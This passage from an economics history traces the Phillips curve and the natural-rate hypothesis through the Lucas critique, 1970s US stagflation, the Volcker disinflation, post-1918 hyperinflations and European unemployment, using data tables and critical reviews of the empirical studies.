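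The model also yields a prediction that Friedman and Phelps had not made. Where general inflation is erratic, producers should learn to ignore changes in their own prices, and extra spending should have little effect on output. Lucas tested this in 1973 with annual figures for 18 countries from 1951 to 1967. In the United States, where total spending was fairly steady, an increase in spending at first raised mainly output. In Argentina, where spending was very erratic, an increase went almost entirely into prices.

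The result agrees with the theory, but it depends on Argentina and Paraguay, the only countries with highly erratic spending. The other sixteen were rather alike. Erratic inflation could also weaken the effect of spending for another reason, since firms that face it will probably revise their prices more often.

Hall and Sargent see Lucas's comparison as strong support for the idea that monetary policy has no lasting real effects, and they say that high-inflation countries did not have lower unemployment. Both claims go further than the data allow. Lucas used output, not unemployment, and measured it as a departure from each country's own trend. These departures average about zero in every country, whatever its inflation rate. His comparison therefore tests how much output responds to a change in spending, and cannot show whether high inflation raises output permanently.

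### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Lucas turned Sargent's point about one regression into a general argument. The coefficients of a fitted equation reflect both features of the economy that policy does not affect, such as technology or the way wage-setters respond to a given expectation of inflation, and the way people form their expectations, which depends on the policy they have learned to expect. If a government adopts a new policy rule, people change how they forecast and act, so the coefficients change. An equation fitted under the old rule can therefore mispredict the new rule's effects, however well it has fitted past data. In Lucas's words, which Vansteenberghe quotes, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

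In the football example, the league's new rule changes how teams play. In Sargent's inflation example, the figure of 0.45 came from a policy that kept returning inflation to 2 per cent, and it would have changed under a policy of holding unemployment at 4 per cent. Lucas made the same point about his own model, in which the data will show what looks like a stable trade-off between inflation and output as long as the average and variance of money growth stay roughly constant.

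The critique gives no estimate of how much the coefficients will change, and they could change very little after a small or temporary change in policy. Later attempts to measure the effect have produced mixed results. Vansteenberghe reports that Rudebusch (2005) found only modest effects in models of monetary policy, while Lindé (2001) argued that a standard test could not detect the problem in the small samples available to economists. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) found that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across changes in policy than older models without them. So the critique is a sound warning about using fitted equations to compare policies, but including rational expectations is not enough on its own to protect a model from the problem.

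### The hypothesis without adaptive expectations

Sargent and Lucas rejected adaptive expectations but kept the natural-rate hypothesis. They could keep it because a vertical long-run curve only requires people to expect roughly the right inflation rate once inflation has been steady for a long time. This condition holds under both adaptive and rational expectations.

Rational expectations make the hypothesis stronger. In Phelps's equation, the forecasting error equals $g(u)$. If people have rational expectations, their errors average zero under any policy they understand. The average of $g(u)$ is then zero too, and if $g$ is a straight line, average unemployment equals the natural rate. Then even inflation that rises every year cannot hold unemployment down, because people forecast the rise. Sargent and Neil Wallace soon concluded that predictable monetary policy could not affect output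 even in the short run.

But the same reasoning made recessions hard to explain. In Lucas's model, output departs from its normal level only while people misjudge the general price level. Gordon objects in his history that monthly price indexes should end such mistakes within about a month, whereas booms and slumps last for years. Lucas eventually gave up the idea that monetary surprises cause most of them, and told an interviewer in the 1990s, "Monetary shocks just aren't that important."

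Economists could reject Lucas's account of recessions without giving up the vertical long-run curve. If contracts and slow price changes explain why unemployment stays high for years, monetary policy can have large effects over those years even if unemployment eventually returns to the natural rate. Gordon came to hold this view. After accepting the natural rate hypothesis, which his own regressions had earlier rejected, he continued to defend active policies against recession.

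### Gordon's change of mind

Gordon's history gives two reasons why economists abandoned the early tests. The estimated coefficient had risen to one by 1972, especially when he let it vary over time, and Sargent's note had shown that the tests were invalid. Goutsmedt and Rubin think this account is too simple, and Gordon's 1972 paper supports them. His best estimate in it was still just under 0.8, and he wrote that he had no evidence of a coefficient as large as one in his sample period. The coefficient he allowed to vary would reach one only at inflation of 7 per cent or more, which the country had not had in those years.

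Gordon adopted the natural-rate hypothesis in 1975. In an article that year, he wrote down a wage equation with a coefficient of one, without estimating it or explaining why he had dropped his earlier models. Goutsmedt and Rubin attribute the change partly to Friedman's influence and partly to Gordon's realising he could accept the hypothesis and still support active policy. Other economists still did not accept it. Solow, in a paper he probably wrote in 1974, preferred Perry's explanation and cited surveys of expected inflation that contradicted Gordon's measure.

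The supporting estimate came two years later, when Gordon (1977), in *Can the Inflation of the 1970s be Explained?*, re-estimated his 1971 wage equation over the same period with revised official figures. The coefficient on past inflation rose to about one, and Perry's measure of changes in the labour market was no longer significant. Gordon wrote that the revisions had "ironically" vindicated the natural-rate hypothesis. When he added the first half of 1971, the coefficient on past inflation was 1.085.

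The improvement did not come from the revisions alone. Gordon had also redefined a tax variable and replaced one of his price indexes with another that left out food and energy. He called these the only changes in the specification, but he did not report how much of the increase was due to each.

Better evidence came from the years after 1971, which he had not used to fit the equation. Its predictions of wage growth up to 1976 improved when he required the coefficient to be exactly one, and the total error over those years fell to slightly more than 1 percentage point. That is a success for the hypothesis, because he had fitted the equation to the calmer 1950s and 1960s, and the later years included price controls and an oil shock.

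But Gordon's equation worked well only when he left food and energy out of his index of the prices firms received for their products, a result that Friedman's account does not explain. With a broader index, the equation predicted far too much wage growth, and Gordon concluded that none of the jump in food and oil prices in 1973–74 had fed into wages. In Friedman's account, workers ask for higher pay because the things they buy cost more, so food and petrol prices should affect wages. Gordon also estimated that consumer prices had almost no separate effect on wages once he controlled for firms' prices. He inferred that firms' demand for labour determined wages and that workers' own reactions had little influence.

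Sargent's objection also applies to the new estimate, but with less force. The regression still measures $b\rho$, the pass-through times the persistence that people expect. If people expect no more than all of last year's inflation to carry over, $\rho$ is at most one, so a product of about one implies that $b$ is at least about one. An estimate near one is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than 0.45 had been against it. It is not conclusive, because past inflation also affects current wages through contracts signed earlier, whatever people expect now. The estimate had also moved from 0.6 to nearly 1.1 for almost the same years after revisions to the data and two small changes to the equation, so it was too fragile to justify either rejecting the hypothesis in 1971 or considering it vindicated in 1977.

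## Inflation and unemployment in the 1970s

Friedman later credited "brute experience" with changing economists' minds about the Phillips curve. The table shows unemployment and inflation during that experience in the United States. The unemployment rates are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*. The inflation rates are changes in the yearly average of consumer prices, from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*.

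| Year | Unemployment rate (%) | Rise in consumer prices (%) | Change in inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.3 | – |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | +1.2 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.8 | +0.3 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.3 | −1.5 |
| 1972 | 5.6 | 3.3 | −1.0 |
| 1973 | 4.9 | 6.2 | +2.9 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.1 | +4.9 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 | −2.0 |
| 1976 | 7.7 | 5.7 | −3.4 |
| 1977 | 7.1 | 6.5 | +0.8 |
| 1978 | 6.1 | 7.6 | +1.1 |
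| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 | +3.7 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 | +2.2 |

In 1980 both unemployment and inflation were at least twice as high as in 1969. No single downward-sloping curve can pass near both years.

### The American record, episode by episode

The late 1960s fit the accelerationist prediction best. From 1966 to 1969 unemployment stayed between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent, while inflation climbed from about 3 per cent to 5.5 per cent, years before the jump in oil prices. The price curve through Samuelson and Solow's points had fitted 1965 to 1967 well, but it gives inflation of only 3.3 per cent for 1969. However, four years is a short test, and the data also fit Perry's explanation that the labour market for prime-age men had tightened.

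In the recession of 1969–70 unemployment rose to about 6 per cent. The old curve implies inflation below 1 per cent for 1970 and slightly falling prices for 1971, but prices rose by 5.8 per cent in 1970 and 4.3 per cent in 1971. If people had come to expect inflation of around 5 per cent, these figures roughly fit Friedman and Phelps's theory, in which inflation stays steady when unemployment is near the natural rate. But the theory did not specify how long inflation would take to fall, and Friedman had expected it to start falling by the end of 1969. Inflation was lower in 1971 and 1972, but President Nixon froze wages and prices in August 1971, so the recession explains only part of the fall.

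Barsky and Kilian (2002), in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*, count the 1970 recession as stagflation that came before any oil shock. They measure inflation with the GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of what a country produces and so excludes imports. It rose by 2.6 per cent a year in the expansion of 1961–69 and by 4.9 per cent in the recession. That comparison exaggerates the increase in inflation, because the average for the expansion includes several years in which prices hardly rose. Inflation did not double in 1970, though its failure to fall was still puzzling.

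The next surge in inflation was much larger, from 3.3 per cent in 1972 to 11.1 per cent in 1974, and unemployment reached 8.5 per cent in 1975. Poor harvests had raised food prices, oil prices quadrupled after the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, and the government lifted its price controls in April 1974. The pattern partly repeated at the end of the decade. Oil prices rose steeply after the Iranian revolution, inflation reached 13.5 per cent in 1980, and unemployment rose from 5.8 to 7.1 per cent.

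Inflation was about 1 per cent in the early 1960s. After each later surge it fell to a higher low point than before, 3.3 per cent in 1972 and 5.7 per cent in 1976. Unemployment was two percentage points higher in 1976 than in 1972, so stronger demand probably does not explain the higher low in 1976. One would expect this pattern if each surge led people to expect more inflation than before.

### What the hypothesis leaves unexplained

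The natural-rate hypothesis implies that inflation rises while a central bank holds unemployment below the natural rate, and that unemployment later returns to that rate. It does not imply that unemployment will then stay well above its old level, as American unemployment did when its average rose from 4.8 per cent in the 1960s to 6.2 per cent in the 1970s.

The equation from the eight-year example in Phelps's model shows how large the gap is. There, each point of unemployment below the natural rate adds half a point to inflation, and people expect last year's inflation. One can turn the equation round and ask what natural rate, $u^*$, would account for each year's change in inflation:

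$$u^*_t = u_t + 2\,(\pi_t - \pi_{t-1})$$

If people expect the previous year's inflation to continue, and inflation rises by half a percentage point for each point that unemployment is below its natural rate, US data imply a believable natural rate of 5.9 per cent for 1969. The same calculation gives 15.4 per cent for 1974, 0.9 per cent for 1976 and 13.2 per cent for 1979. The half-point is an invented number, but no reasonable replacement makes the results steady. The natural rate depends on the structure of the labour market, which does not change that fast, so something other than low unemployment and expectations was moving inflation.

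Economists add further assumptions to reconcile the prediction with the data. One is that unemployment must stay above the natural rate for a time to bring inflation down. This helps explain 1975 and 1976, when unemployment was very high and inflation fell by more than five points. It cannot explain the decade as a whole, because inflation ended much higher than it began. In the straight-line model, average unemployment must therefore have been below the natural rate, which would have had to average 7.6 per cent from 1969 to 1980.

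Another assumption is that the natural rate rose. In his Nobel lecture Friedman said that it clearly had, for two reasons. One was similar to Perry's point about the changing labour force, to which Friedman added part-time workers. The other was that unemployment insurance had become more generous, so people who lost their jobs could wait longer before taking another. Friedman did not estimate how much either had added, and it is hard to believe that together they raised the natural rate from about 5 per cent to 7.6.

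The remaining assumption is a supply shock, an event that raises costs and so can raise inflation and unemployment together. With $s$ for the shock, and a natural rate of 5 per cent, the equation becomes

$$\pi_t = \pi^e_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - u_t) + s_t$$

Suppose that inflation is 3 per cent and unemployment is at the natural rate. A rise in oil prices then adds four points to inflation for one year, taking it to 7 per cent. The next year $s$ is zero again, because oil is still expensive but its price has stopped rising. If people see the jump as a one-off, they still expect 3 per cent, and inflation returns to 3 per cent by itself. If they expect inflation to match last year's, it stays at 7 per cent, and bringing it back to 3 takes eight point-years of extra unemployment. Unemployment may rise even before the central bank reacts, because households that pay more for imported oil have less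 to spend on other things.

So supply shocks and expectations are not simply competing explanations. A shock can start a burst of inflation, and expectations determine whether it lasts.

### Friedman's Nobel lecture

Friedman gave the lecture in December 1976, when he could already see most of this. He said that recent experience had left him less satisfied with his work on inflation and unemployment than with his work on what drives total spending. His hypothesis implied that higher inflation would leave unemployment unchanged, but he saw that higher inflation had often come with higher unemployment. He admitted that the hypothesis in its existing form was not "rich enough" to explain this.

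His evidence was a set of five-year averages for France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Britain and the United States:

| Period | Seven countries: inflation | Seven countries: unemployment | Britain: inflation | Britain: unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–60 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1961–65 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 1966–70 | 4.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 1971–75 | 9.3% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 3.2% |

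Between the late 1950s and the early 1960s, inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions in five of the seven countries Friedman compared, as the Phillips curve predicts. They did so in four countries between the early and late 1960s, and only in Italy between the late 1960s and the early 1970s. In Britain, both rose across all three intervals. Friedman quoted the prime minister, James Callaghan, who had told the Labour Party conference in September 1976 that governments could no longer spend their way out of a recession. Callaghan said that if the option had ever existed, "it only worked by injecting bigger doses of inflation into the economy", and that higher unemployment followed.

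Friedman warned that the seven countries were not independent tests, because the oil crisis had hit them all at once. He thought that in most of them inflation and unemployment had started rising together before 1973. His own averages give that claim little support, though Britain fits it much better. From the early to the late 1960s, average inflation rose by 0.4 percentage points and average unemployment by 0.2, but in most of the countries the two still moved in opposite directions.

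He explained the upward slope as a feature of a long transition. Americans and Britons had lived for well over a century with prices that rose in wars and fell back afterwards, and their contracts and laws assumed a normal price level. High inflation broke that assumption. It was also erratic, because governments that had never chosen inflation as a policy kept swinging between fighting it and fighting unemployment. Friedman argued that this could raise the natural rate itself in several ways:

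- Long contracts become risky when nobody can predict inflation, but people take time to shorten them or link them to a price index.
- As in Lucas's model, a firm learns less from a rise in its own price, so prices become worse guides to what to produce and where to work.
- Governments respond with controls on wages and prices, which distort relative prices further.

Friedman expected the long-run curve to be vertical again once institutions had adapted. He thought the experience of Latin American countries with chronically high inflation was consistent with this. He also expected a successful return to low inflation to require new adjustments, which might again raise unemployment for a while.

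The mechanism is plausible, but Friedman acknowledged that its effect on efficiency is clearer than its effect on unemployment. A firm that faces more uncertainty might keep spare workers on, which would lower unemployment. A larger problem is that he said the transition might last for decades. A curve that slopes down for a few years, slopes up for a few decades and is vertical in what he called the "long-long-run" would fit almost any record a researcher could collect in one lifetime. He offered the idea as a conjecture, and it deserves much less confidence than his 1967 argument.

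### Food, oil and the end of price controls

The American economist Alan Blinder set out the classic supply-shock account of 1970s inflation in a 1979 book. According to Barsky and Kilian's summary, he attributed the mid-1970s surge, and the recession after it, to rising food prices in 1972–74, rising oil prices in 1973 and the removal of price controls in 1974, and he denied that the inflation was a "monetary phenomenon". In 2008 Blinder and Jeremy Rudd re-examined the evidence with revised data and newer estimates, and concluded that the account held up very well for both of the decade's inflation surges.

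The price controls mainly affected the timing of inflation. They kept firms from charging what they otherwise would have, which held down measured inflation in 1973. When the controls ended, firms caught up, so part of the rise in measured inflation from 6.2 per cent in 1973 to 11.1 per cent in 1974 was inflation that the controls had delayed.

This account explains the speed of the surges better than expectations can, and it also helps explain why inflation fell so quickly. In the straight-line example, with a natural rate of 5 per cent, the unemployment of 1975 and 1976 would have lowered inflation by about 3 points, but inflation fell by 5.4 points. If part of the 1974 peak was a one-off rise in food, oil and previously controlled prices, that part would have dropped out of the inflation figures whatever the level of unemployment.

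But food and oil cannot explain why inflation had reached 5.5 per cent by 1969. Nor do they easily explain why it was 5.7 per cent in 1976, when the worst of the shocks was over and unemployment was 7.7 per cent. In 1962, inflation had been about 1 per cent with lower unemployment, at 5.5 per cent. So even on Blinder's account, expectations or some other source of persistence, such as long wage contracts, must explain much of the inflation before the first surge and between the surges.

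### Money as the cause of the oil-price rise

Barsky and Kilian think economists have the causation partly backwards. In their account, rapid money growth produced a worldwide boom, which raised the prices of commodities, including oil. They argue that the two big price increases by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, would have been far less likely without excess demand for oil, though they do not deny that politics affected its decisions.

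Money growth in ten industrial countries rose sharply in 1971–72 and again in 1977–78, each time shortly before a surge in world inflation. The expansion began in the United States and spread because other central banks created money to buy dollars, trying to hold their exchange rates against the dollar.

Other raw materials also became expensive before oil did. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, and by early 1974 it was almost four times its October 1972 level. Lumber and wood pulp prices almost doubled between 1971 and 1974. Barsky and Kilian found no sign of supply problems in these markets, and they excluded food because harvests had been poor. They suggest that oil prices rose later because companies bought most of their oil under long-term contracts.

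The recession also began to develop before the oil shock. The Federal Reserve started tightening in early 1973, and consumers' expectations and the index of leading economic indicators peaked that January, nine months before the war. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence in 1973–74 came before the oil shock.

To show that money alone could have produced stagflation, Barsky and Kilian built a small model in which firms learn slowly that policy has changed. Its price equation is

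$$p_t = \omega_t\,(2p_{t-1} - p_{t-2}) + (1-\omega_t)\,[\,p_t + \beta(y_t - y^*_t)\,], \qquad \omega_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $p$ is the logarithm of the price level, $y - y^*$ is the gap between output and its normal level, and $t$ counts quarters. A share $\omega_t$ of firms is "sleepy" and raises prices by last quarter's inflation. The others have noticed the new policy and set prices according to the current price level and the strength of demand. With $\lambda$ at 0.08, slightly more than half of firms are still sleepy after two years.

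In the model, the central bank raises money growth by 4 percentage points a year. Firms that are slow to react hold inflation down at first, so the extra money mostly raises output, which peaks after about two years. Inflation peaks about a year later. In between, output falls while inflation is still rising, without any supply shock. If the expansion starts in early 1971, the model gives inflation of 5.1 per cent a year up to the third quarter of 1973 and 10.4 per cent from then to early 1975. Actual inflation, measured by the deflator, was 4.9 and 9.6 per cent.

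The match is less impressive than it looks, because Barsky and Kilian chose the starting date themselves and chose $\lambda$ to give the model the best chance of matching the timing of the cycle. The exercise shows that slow learning could generate a stagflation of about the right size, which many economists had doubted, but not that slow learning caused the stagflation of the 1970s.

Their other main argument is based on the deflator, which excludes imports. More expensive imported oil directly raises consumer prices but not the deflator, yet the deflator rose by about 9 per cent a year in both surges. It hardly responded when oil prices collapsed in 1986 and jumped in 1990 and 1999. They conclude that the close association of the 1970s was largely coincidental.

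That conclusion is too strong. Workers bargain over what their pay will buy, so a jump in consumer prices can raise wages and then the prices of domestic goods, particularly if people expect the central bank to let it happen. In *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation* (2009), Kilian describes the view that an oil shock does not lead to sustained inflation when the public believes the central bank is committed to stable prices. The public had more reason to believe in that commitment after the early 1980s. Later oil shocks may therefore have had only mild effects on inflation because expectations had changed, in which case they are weak evidence about the effect of oil prices in 1974.

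Expectations play a much larger part in the monetary account than in Blinder's. In Barsky and Kilian's model, stagflation results from slow adjustment to a new rate of inflation, essentially the process Friedman had described. Their evidence that a boom was under way before October 1973 is strong, and Friedman and Phelps would expect inflation to rise in a demand boom with unemployment at 4.9 per cent. But the price of oil quadrupled within months, a far larger rise than that of lumber or pulp, and the obvious reasons are a war and an embargo. The most reasonable reading is that excess demand and rising expectations caused inflation to drift upward from 1965 on, and that food, oil and the end of controls made the peaks as high as they were.

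### Why the Federal Reserve let inflation rise

Some economists think the Federal Reserve aimed for too little unemployment, like the central bank in Friedman's hypothetical case, because it believed in a lasting trade-off. Sargent later modelled a central bank that keeps re-estimating its Phillips curve. Data from a period of low inflation show a trade-off, the bank uses it, and inflation rises. The trade-off then disappears from the bank's estimates, and the bank stops trying to use it. Giorgio Primiceri added in a 2006 paper that policymakers underestimated both the natural rate and the persistence of inflation, and that for some years their estimates implied that reducing inflation would cause too much unemployment. Gordon's 1970 equation, with its lasting trade-off, is an example of the kind of estimate these models describe.

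Barsky and Kilian also list belief in the Phillips curve among the causes, though they cite only Samuelson and Solow's 1960 paper for it, and Forder disputes that reading of the paper. Their own account of Arthur Burns, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1970, counts against this explanation because it shows that he did not assume people would ignore inflation. Burns was worried about expected inflation by December 1970, and by 1971 he thought it had risen because consumer prices had been climbing since 1965.

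Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, thinks policymakers misread the state of the economy. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, tested the 1970s against the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 and that many economists regard as a description of good policy:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ (inflation − 2) + ½ (output gap)

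All the terms are in per cent, and the output gap is the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. If officials follow the rule but believe that output is 8 per cent below normal when it is really 2 per cent below, they will set the interest rate 3 points too low. Using the figures the government had published at the time, Orphanides found that following the rule would have led to policy not very different from the Federal Reserve's. According to Barsky and Kilian, officials had underestimated output after both recessions and greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce. They had missed a slowdown in productivity and a rise in the natural rate of unemployment.

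On this explanation, a central bank could have accepted everything in Friedman's address and still caused the inflation, because holding unemployment below the natural rate by mistake has the same effect as doing it on purpose. The finding also supports the address's warning, which its admirers mention less often, that nobody can measure the natural rate well enough to aim at it.

Burns also tolerated fast money growth because he did not think it was the main cause of inflation. Nelson recounts that during 1970 Burns came to blame rising costs, above all the power of unions, and called for direct limits on wages and prices. Friedman replied that some countries had strong unions and no inflation. He argued that American firms' labour costs had risen sharply after 1964, but not in the four years before, because total demand had grown faster. He later described rising costs as a result of inflation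 rather than its cause.

President Nixon introduced wage and price controls on 15 August 1971 with Burns's support, starting with a three-month freeze. Friedman called them "purely cosmetic", but they were popular with business leaders and many economists. Arthur Okun, who had helped to design the informal guidelines of the 1960s, predicted in December 1972 that some form of control would last "for the rest of our lives", but the controls ended sixteen months later.

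Price controls made monetary expansion look safer than it was, because they kept prices down while money growth was high. On the day he imposed them, Nixon also ended the convertibility of dollars into gold, which had underpinned the post-war system of fixed exchange rates and somewhat limited American inflation. Barsky and Kilian give the end of convertibility a large role, and it probably made the later expansion easier. But it cannot have started the expansion, because by one of the measures they use, policy had been strongly expansionary since the middle of 1970.

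The Federal Reserve returned to expansionary monetary policy from late 1974 until 1977, after a year of 11 per cent inflation. Barsky and Kilian suggest that officials attributed part of that inflation to oil and other special factors, and so drew no lesson about monetary policy from it. But Barsky and Kilian give more weight to politics. Reducing inflation substantially meant high unemployment for an uncertain length of time, and they think the Federal Reserve had no mandate for that until double-digit inflation returned at the end of the decade.

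## Disinflation and lasting unemployment after 1979

Friedman and Phelps's theory also implies that a central bank can lower inflation by holding unemployment above the natural rate for a time, and that unemployment can then return to that rate while inflation stays low. Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, came close to testing this. He tightened monetary policy enough to cause a deep recession, and inflation fell sharply.

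### The American disinflation and its cost

| Year | Unemployment rate (%) | Rise in consumer prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| 1981 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| 1982 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
| 1983 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 1984 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 1985 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 1986 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 1987 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 1988 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The table uses the same series as the one for the 1970s. Inflation fell while unemployment was high. Apart from a dip in 1986, when oil prices collapsed, inflation then stayed near 4 per cent as unemployment fell. In 1988 unemployment was slightly lower than in 1979, and inflation was 7 percentage points lower. If there were a lasting trade-off, such a large fall in inflation should have raised unemployment permanently. Krugman, in *The death of acceleration* (2018), cites the slump of the early 1980s as a time when the accelerationist view seemed to describe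 inflation well.

The extra unemployment needed to reduce inflation depends on the natural rate. If that rate was 6 per cent, unemployment exceeded it by a total of 11.6 point-years from 1981 to 1985. Inflation fell by 9.9 points, so each point of disinflation took about 1.2 point-years of extra unemployment. The figure is 1.7 if the natural rate was 5 per cent and 0.7 if it was 7 per cent.

These figures understate how much unemployment it took to reduce inflation. Until 1983 the consumer price index included mortgage interest in the cost of housing, so Volcker's interest-rate rises pushed measured inflation up. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) uses a series that applies modern methods to the earlier years and leaves out food and energy. In that series, inflation rose from 7 per cent in 1979 to 10 per cent in 1981, then fell to 4 per cent by 1986.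 Assuming a natural rate of 6 per cent, each point of disinflation took about 1.8 point-years of unemployment above that rate.

Many economists had expected disinflation to reduce output more than it did. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, quotes a widely cited estimate that each percentage point reduction in inflation would lower output by $220 billion, almost 9 per cent of the $2,500 billion the economy produced in a year. Under Okun's rule of thumb, an extra point of unemployment lasting a year goes with 2 to 3 per cent less output, which implies an actual loss of roughly 2½ to 5½ per cent of a year's output for each point of inflation.

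### A steep curve or a change in expectations

Inflation may have fallen so quickly because it was very sensitive to unemployment. If people expect last year's inflation to continue, economists can estimate this sensitivity by comparing the yearly change in inflation with the gap between unemployment and the natural rate. For 1960 to 1983, they estimate that each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate lowered inflation by 0.67 points a year.

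The other explanation is that people changed their minds about future policy. Hall and Sargent give the example of an "inflation hawk" taking over a central bank, after which people might sensibly expect inflation to fall faster than past inflation alone would suggest. Hazell and colleagues express this idea in an equation that can be written as

$$\pi_t = \pi^{L}_t - \psi\,\tilde u_t + \omega_t$$

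Here $\pi^{L}$ is the inflation people expect in the long run, $\tilde u$ is the amount by which unemployment exceeds its expected long-run level, and $\omega$ stands for supply shocks. Because $\pi^{L}$ has a coefficient of one, if people come to expect the central bank to accept 4 per cent inflation instead of 8, inflation falls by four points even if unemployment doesn't change.

Higher unemployment and lower expected inflation may reduce inflation at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose that the slope $\psi$ is 0.3, unemployment rises by 4 points, and people who see the central bank tolerate this come to expect 3 points less inflation in the long run. Inflation falls by 4.2 points, but unemployment directly accounts for only 1.2 points of that. A researcher who can't see the change in expectations will attribute the whole fall to unemployment and estimate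 a slope of 1.05.

Comparing American states avoids this problem. Emi Nakamura, one of the economists who did the study, gives the example of a recession in Texas but not Illinois (Nakamura 2022). Both states use the dollar and have the same central bank, so people in both should expect the same long-run inflation. If that expectation falls by 3 percentage points, it falls in both states, and subtracting Illinois's inflation from Texas's removes the effect. The remaining difference reflects the extra unemployment in Texas.

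Hazell and colleagues did this for many states at once by removing whatever was common to all of them in each quarter. This also removes national supply shocks, such as a rise in oil prices that affects every state equally. They built price indexes for each state from individual prices that government staff collected from 1978 to 2018. They focused on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because a firm that sets one price for the whole country won't lower it for a recession in Texas.

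Local supply problems could still distort the comparison. As a check, the researchers used only the changes in local unemployment that they could trace to national demand for what each state produces. An oil boom, for example, brings more customers to Texas restaurants without changing how they operate. Over the full period, the researchers' preferred measure of the slope was the same with or without this restriction.

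In state data that include national movements, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.45 points less inflation in 1978–90 and almost no difference in inflation in 1991–2018. With national movements removed, the figures were 0.20 for the first period and 0.09 for the second. Most of the apparent steepness of the Phillips curve in the Volcker years therefore came from something that affected all states together, most likely a change in long-run inflation expectations.

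These figures leave out housing. Rents respond more strongly to unemployment, and when Hazell and colleagues included them, they calculated that the 5-point rise in unemployment between 1979 and 1982 lowered inflation by only about 2 points. Long-run expected inflation fell by about 4 points between 1981 and 1986, roughly two-thirds of the fall in inflation. In the 2022 published version of their article, they conclude that the disinflation was mostly due to changing expectations about long-run monetary policy.

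The evidence is good but weaker than that conclusion suggests. The early-period estimate of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.11. The figure for rents comes from 2001 to 2017, so the researchers had to assume that rents behaved similarly in 1980. They took long-run expectations from professional forecasters, who do not set wages. Vansteenberghe points out that a slope estimated across regions equals the national slope only if a particular model of the economy is right.

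A change in expectations would not have made the disinflation painless. Hazell and colleagues think it plausible that Volcker convinced the public by letting unemployment rise so high and keeping his job. If so, the recession still helped lower inflation, though mainly by changing beliefs. Their finding counts against adaptive expectations but not against the natural-rate hypothesis, which does not depend on expectations being adaptive.

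### Four hyperinflations that stopped

Sargent had argued in 1982 that inflation has no momentum of its own. It seems to persist because people correctly expect governments to go on running deficits and creating money. He concluded that a government could stop inflation at a much lower cost than the $220 billion estimate implied if it made a visible and binding change to its whole way of setting policy. His evidence came from Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany after the First World War.

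Austrian retail prices rose about 200-fold between January 1921 and September 1922. They then stopped rising, and by December they were 13 per cent lower. The currency had steadied in late August, when the League of Nations began serious talks on a rescue, although the government was still printing money to cover its deficit. Under the agreement that followed, Austria received an international loan, set up an independent central bank that could not finance the deficit, and promised to dismiss 100,000 state employees. The number of banknotes in circulation grew more than sixfold by the end of 1924 without restarting the inflation. Sargent's explanation is that gold, foreign assets and commercial loans backed the new notes, instead of government debt that nobody expected taxes to repay.

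The effect on jobs is less clear. The number of Austrians receiving unemployment benefit rose from 8,700 in December 1921 to 83,000 a year later and 167,000 in March 1923, before falling to 76,000 in November. Sargent could not separate the effect of ending the inflation from that of the break-up of the Austro-Hungarian empire, but he considered the loss minor compared with the American estimate. Hungary's unemployment figures begin only after prices had stabilised. In Germany output per head rose by over 40 per cent in 1924, though the French occupation of the industrial Ruhr had depressed output in 1923.

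The economic historian Harold James, however, finds in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* (2024) that stabilisation in Germany and Poland brought substantial recession and unemployment. The economist Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, objects that the four inflations were really one. The countries had come out of the same war, and the League helped both Austria and Hungary, so the four cases are not independent tests.

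Sargent's hyperinflation cases show that even extreme inflation can stop within weeks, which is hard to explain if people only extrapolate from the past. But they are a poor guide to how much unemployment results from bringing inflation down from 10 per cent. Few people sign long contracts in a currency that is losing value every week, so a hyperinflation leaves behind few old agreements that keep wages rising. In the United States in 1980, by contrast, many workers had wage contracts lasting several years. Defenders of Sargent's view can argue that a recession followed because Volcker's policy was not fully credible at first. They may be right, but without a separate measure of credibility, the same argument could explain a recession of any size.

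### Unemployment in Europe

Western European unemployment is harder to explain with the natural-rate hypothesis. Unemployment there rose through the 1970s, rose again when governments tightened policy in the 1980s, and stayed high. The table shows European Commission figures from Blanchard and Summers's *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986).

| Period | Britain | France | West Germany |
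|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–70 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1971–75 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 1976–80 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| 1981 | 9.2% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 11.6% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 1985 | 12.0% | 10.7% | 8.4% |

If the natural rate had stayed near its 1960s level, unemployment of 12 per cent should have made British inflation fall rapidly. Instead, it rose from 4.4 per cent in 1984 to 5.5 per cent in 1985. German inflation edged up from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, and French inflation fell from 7.0 to 5.7 per cent.

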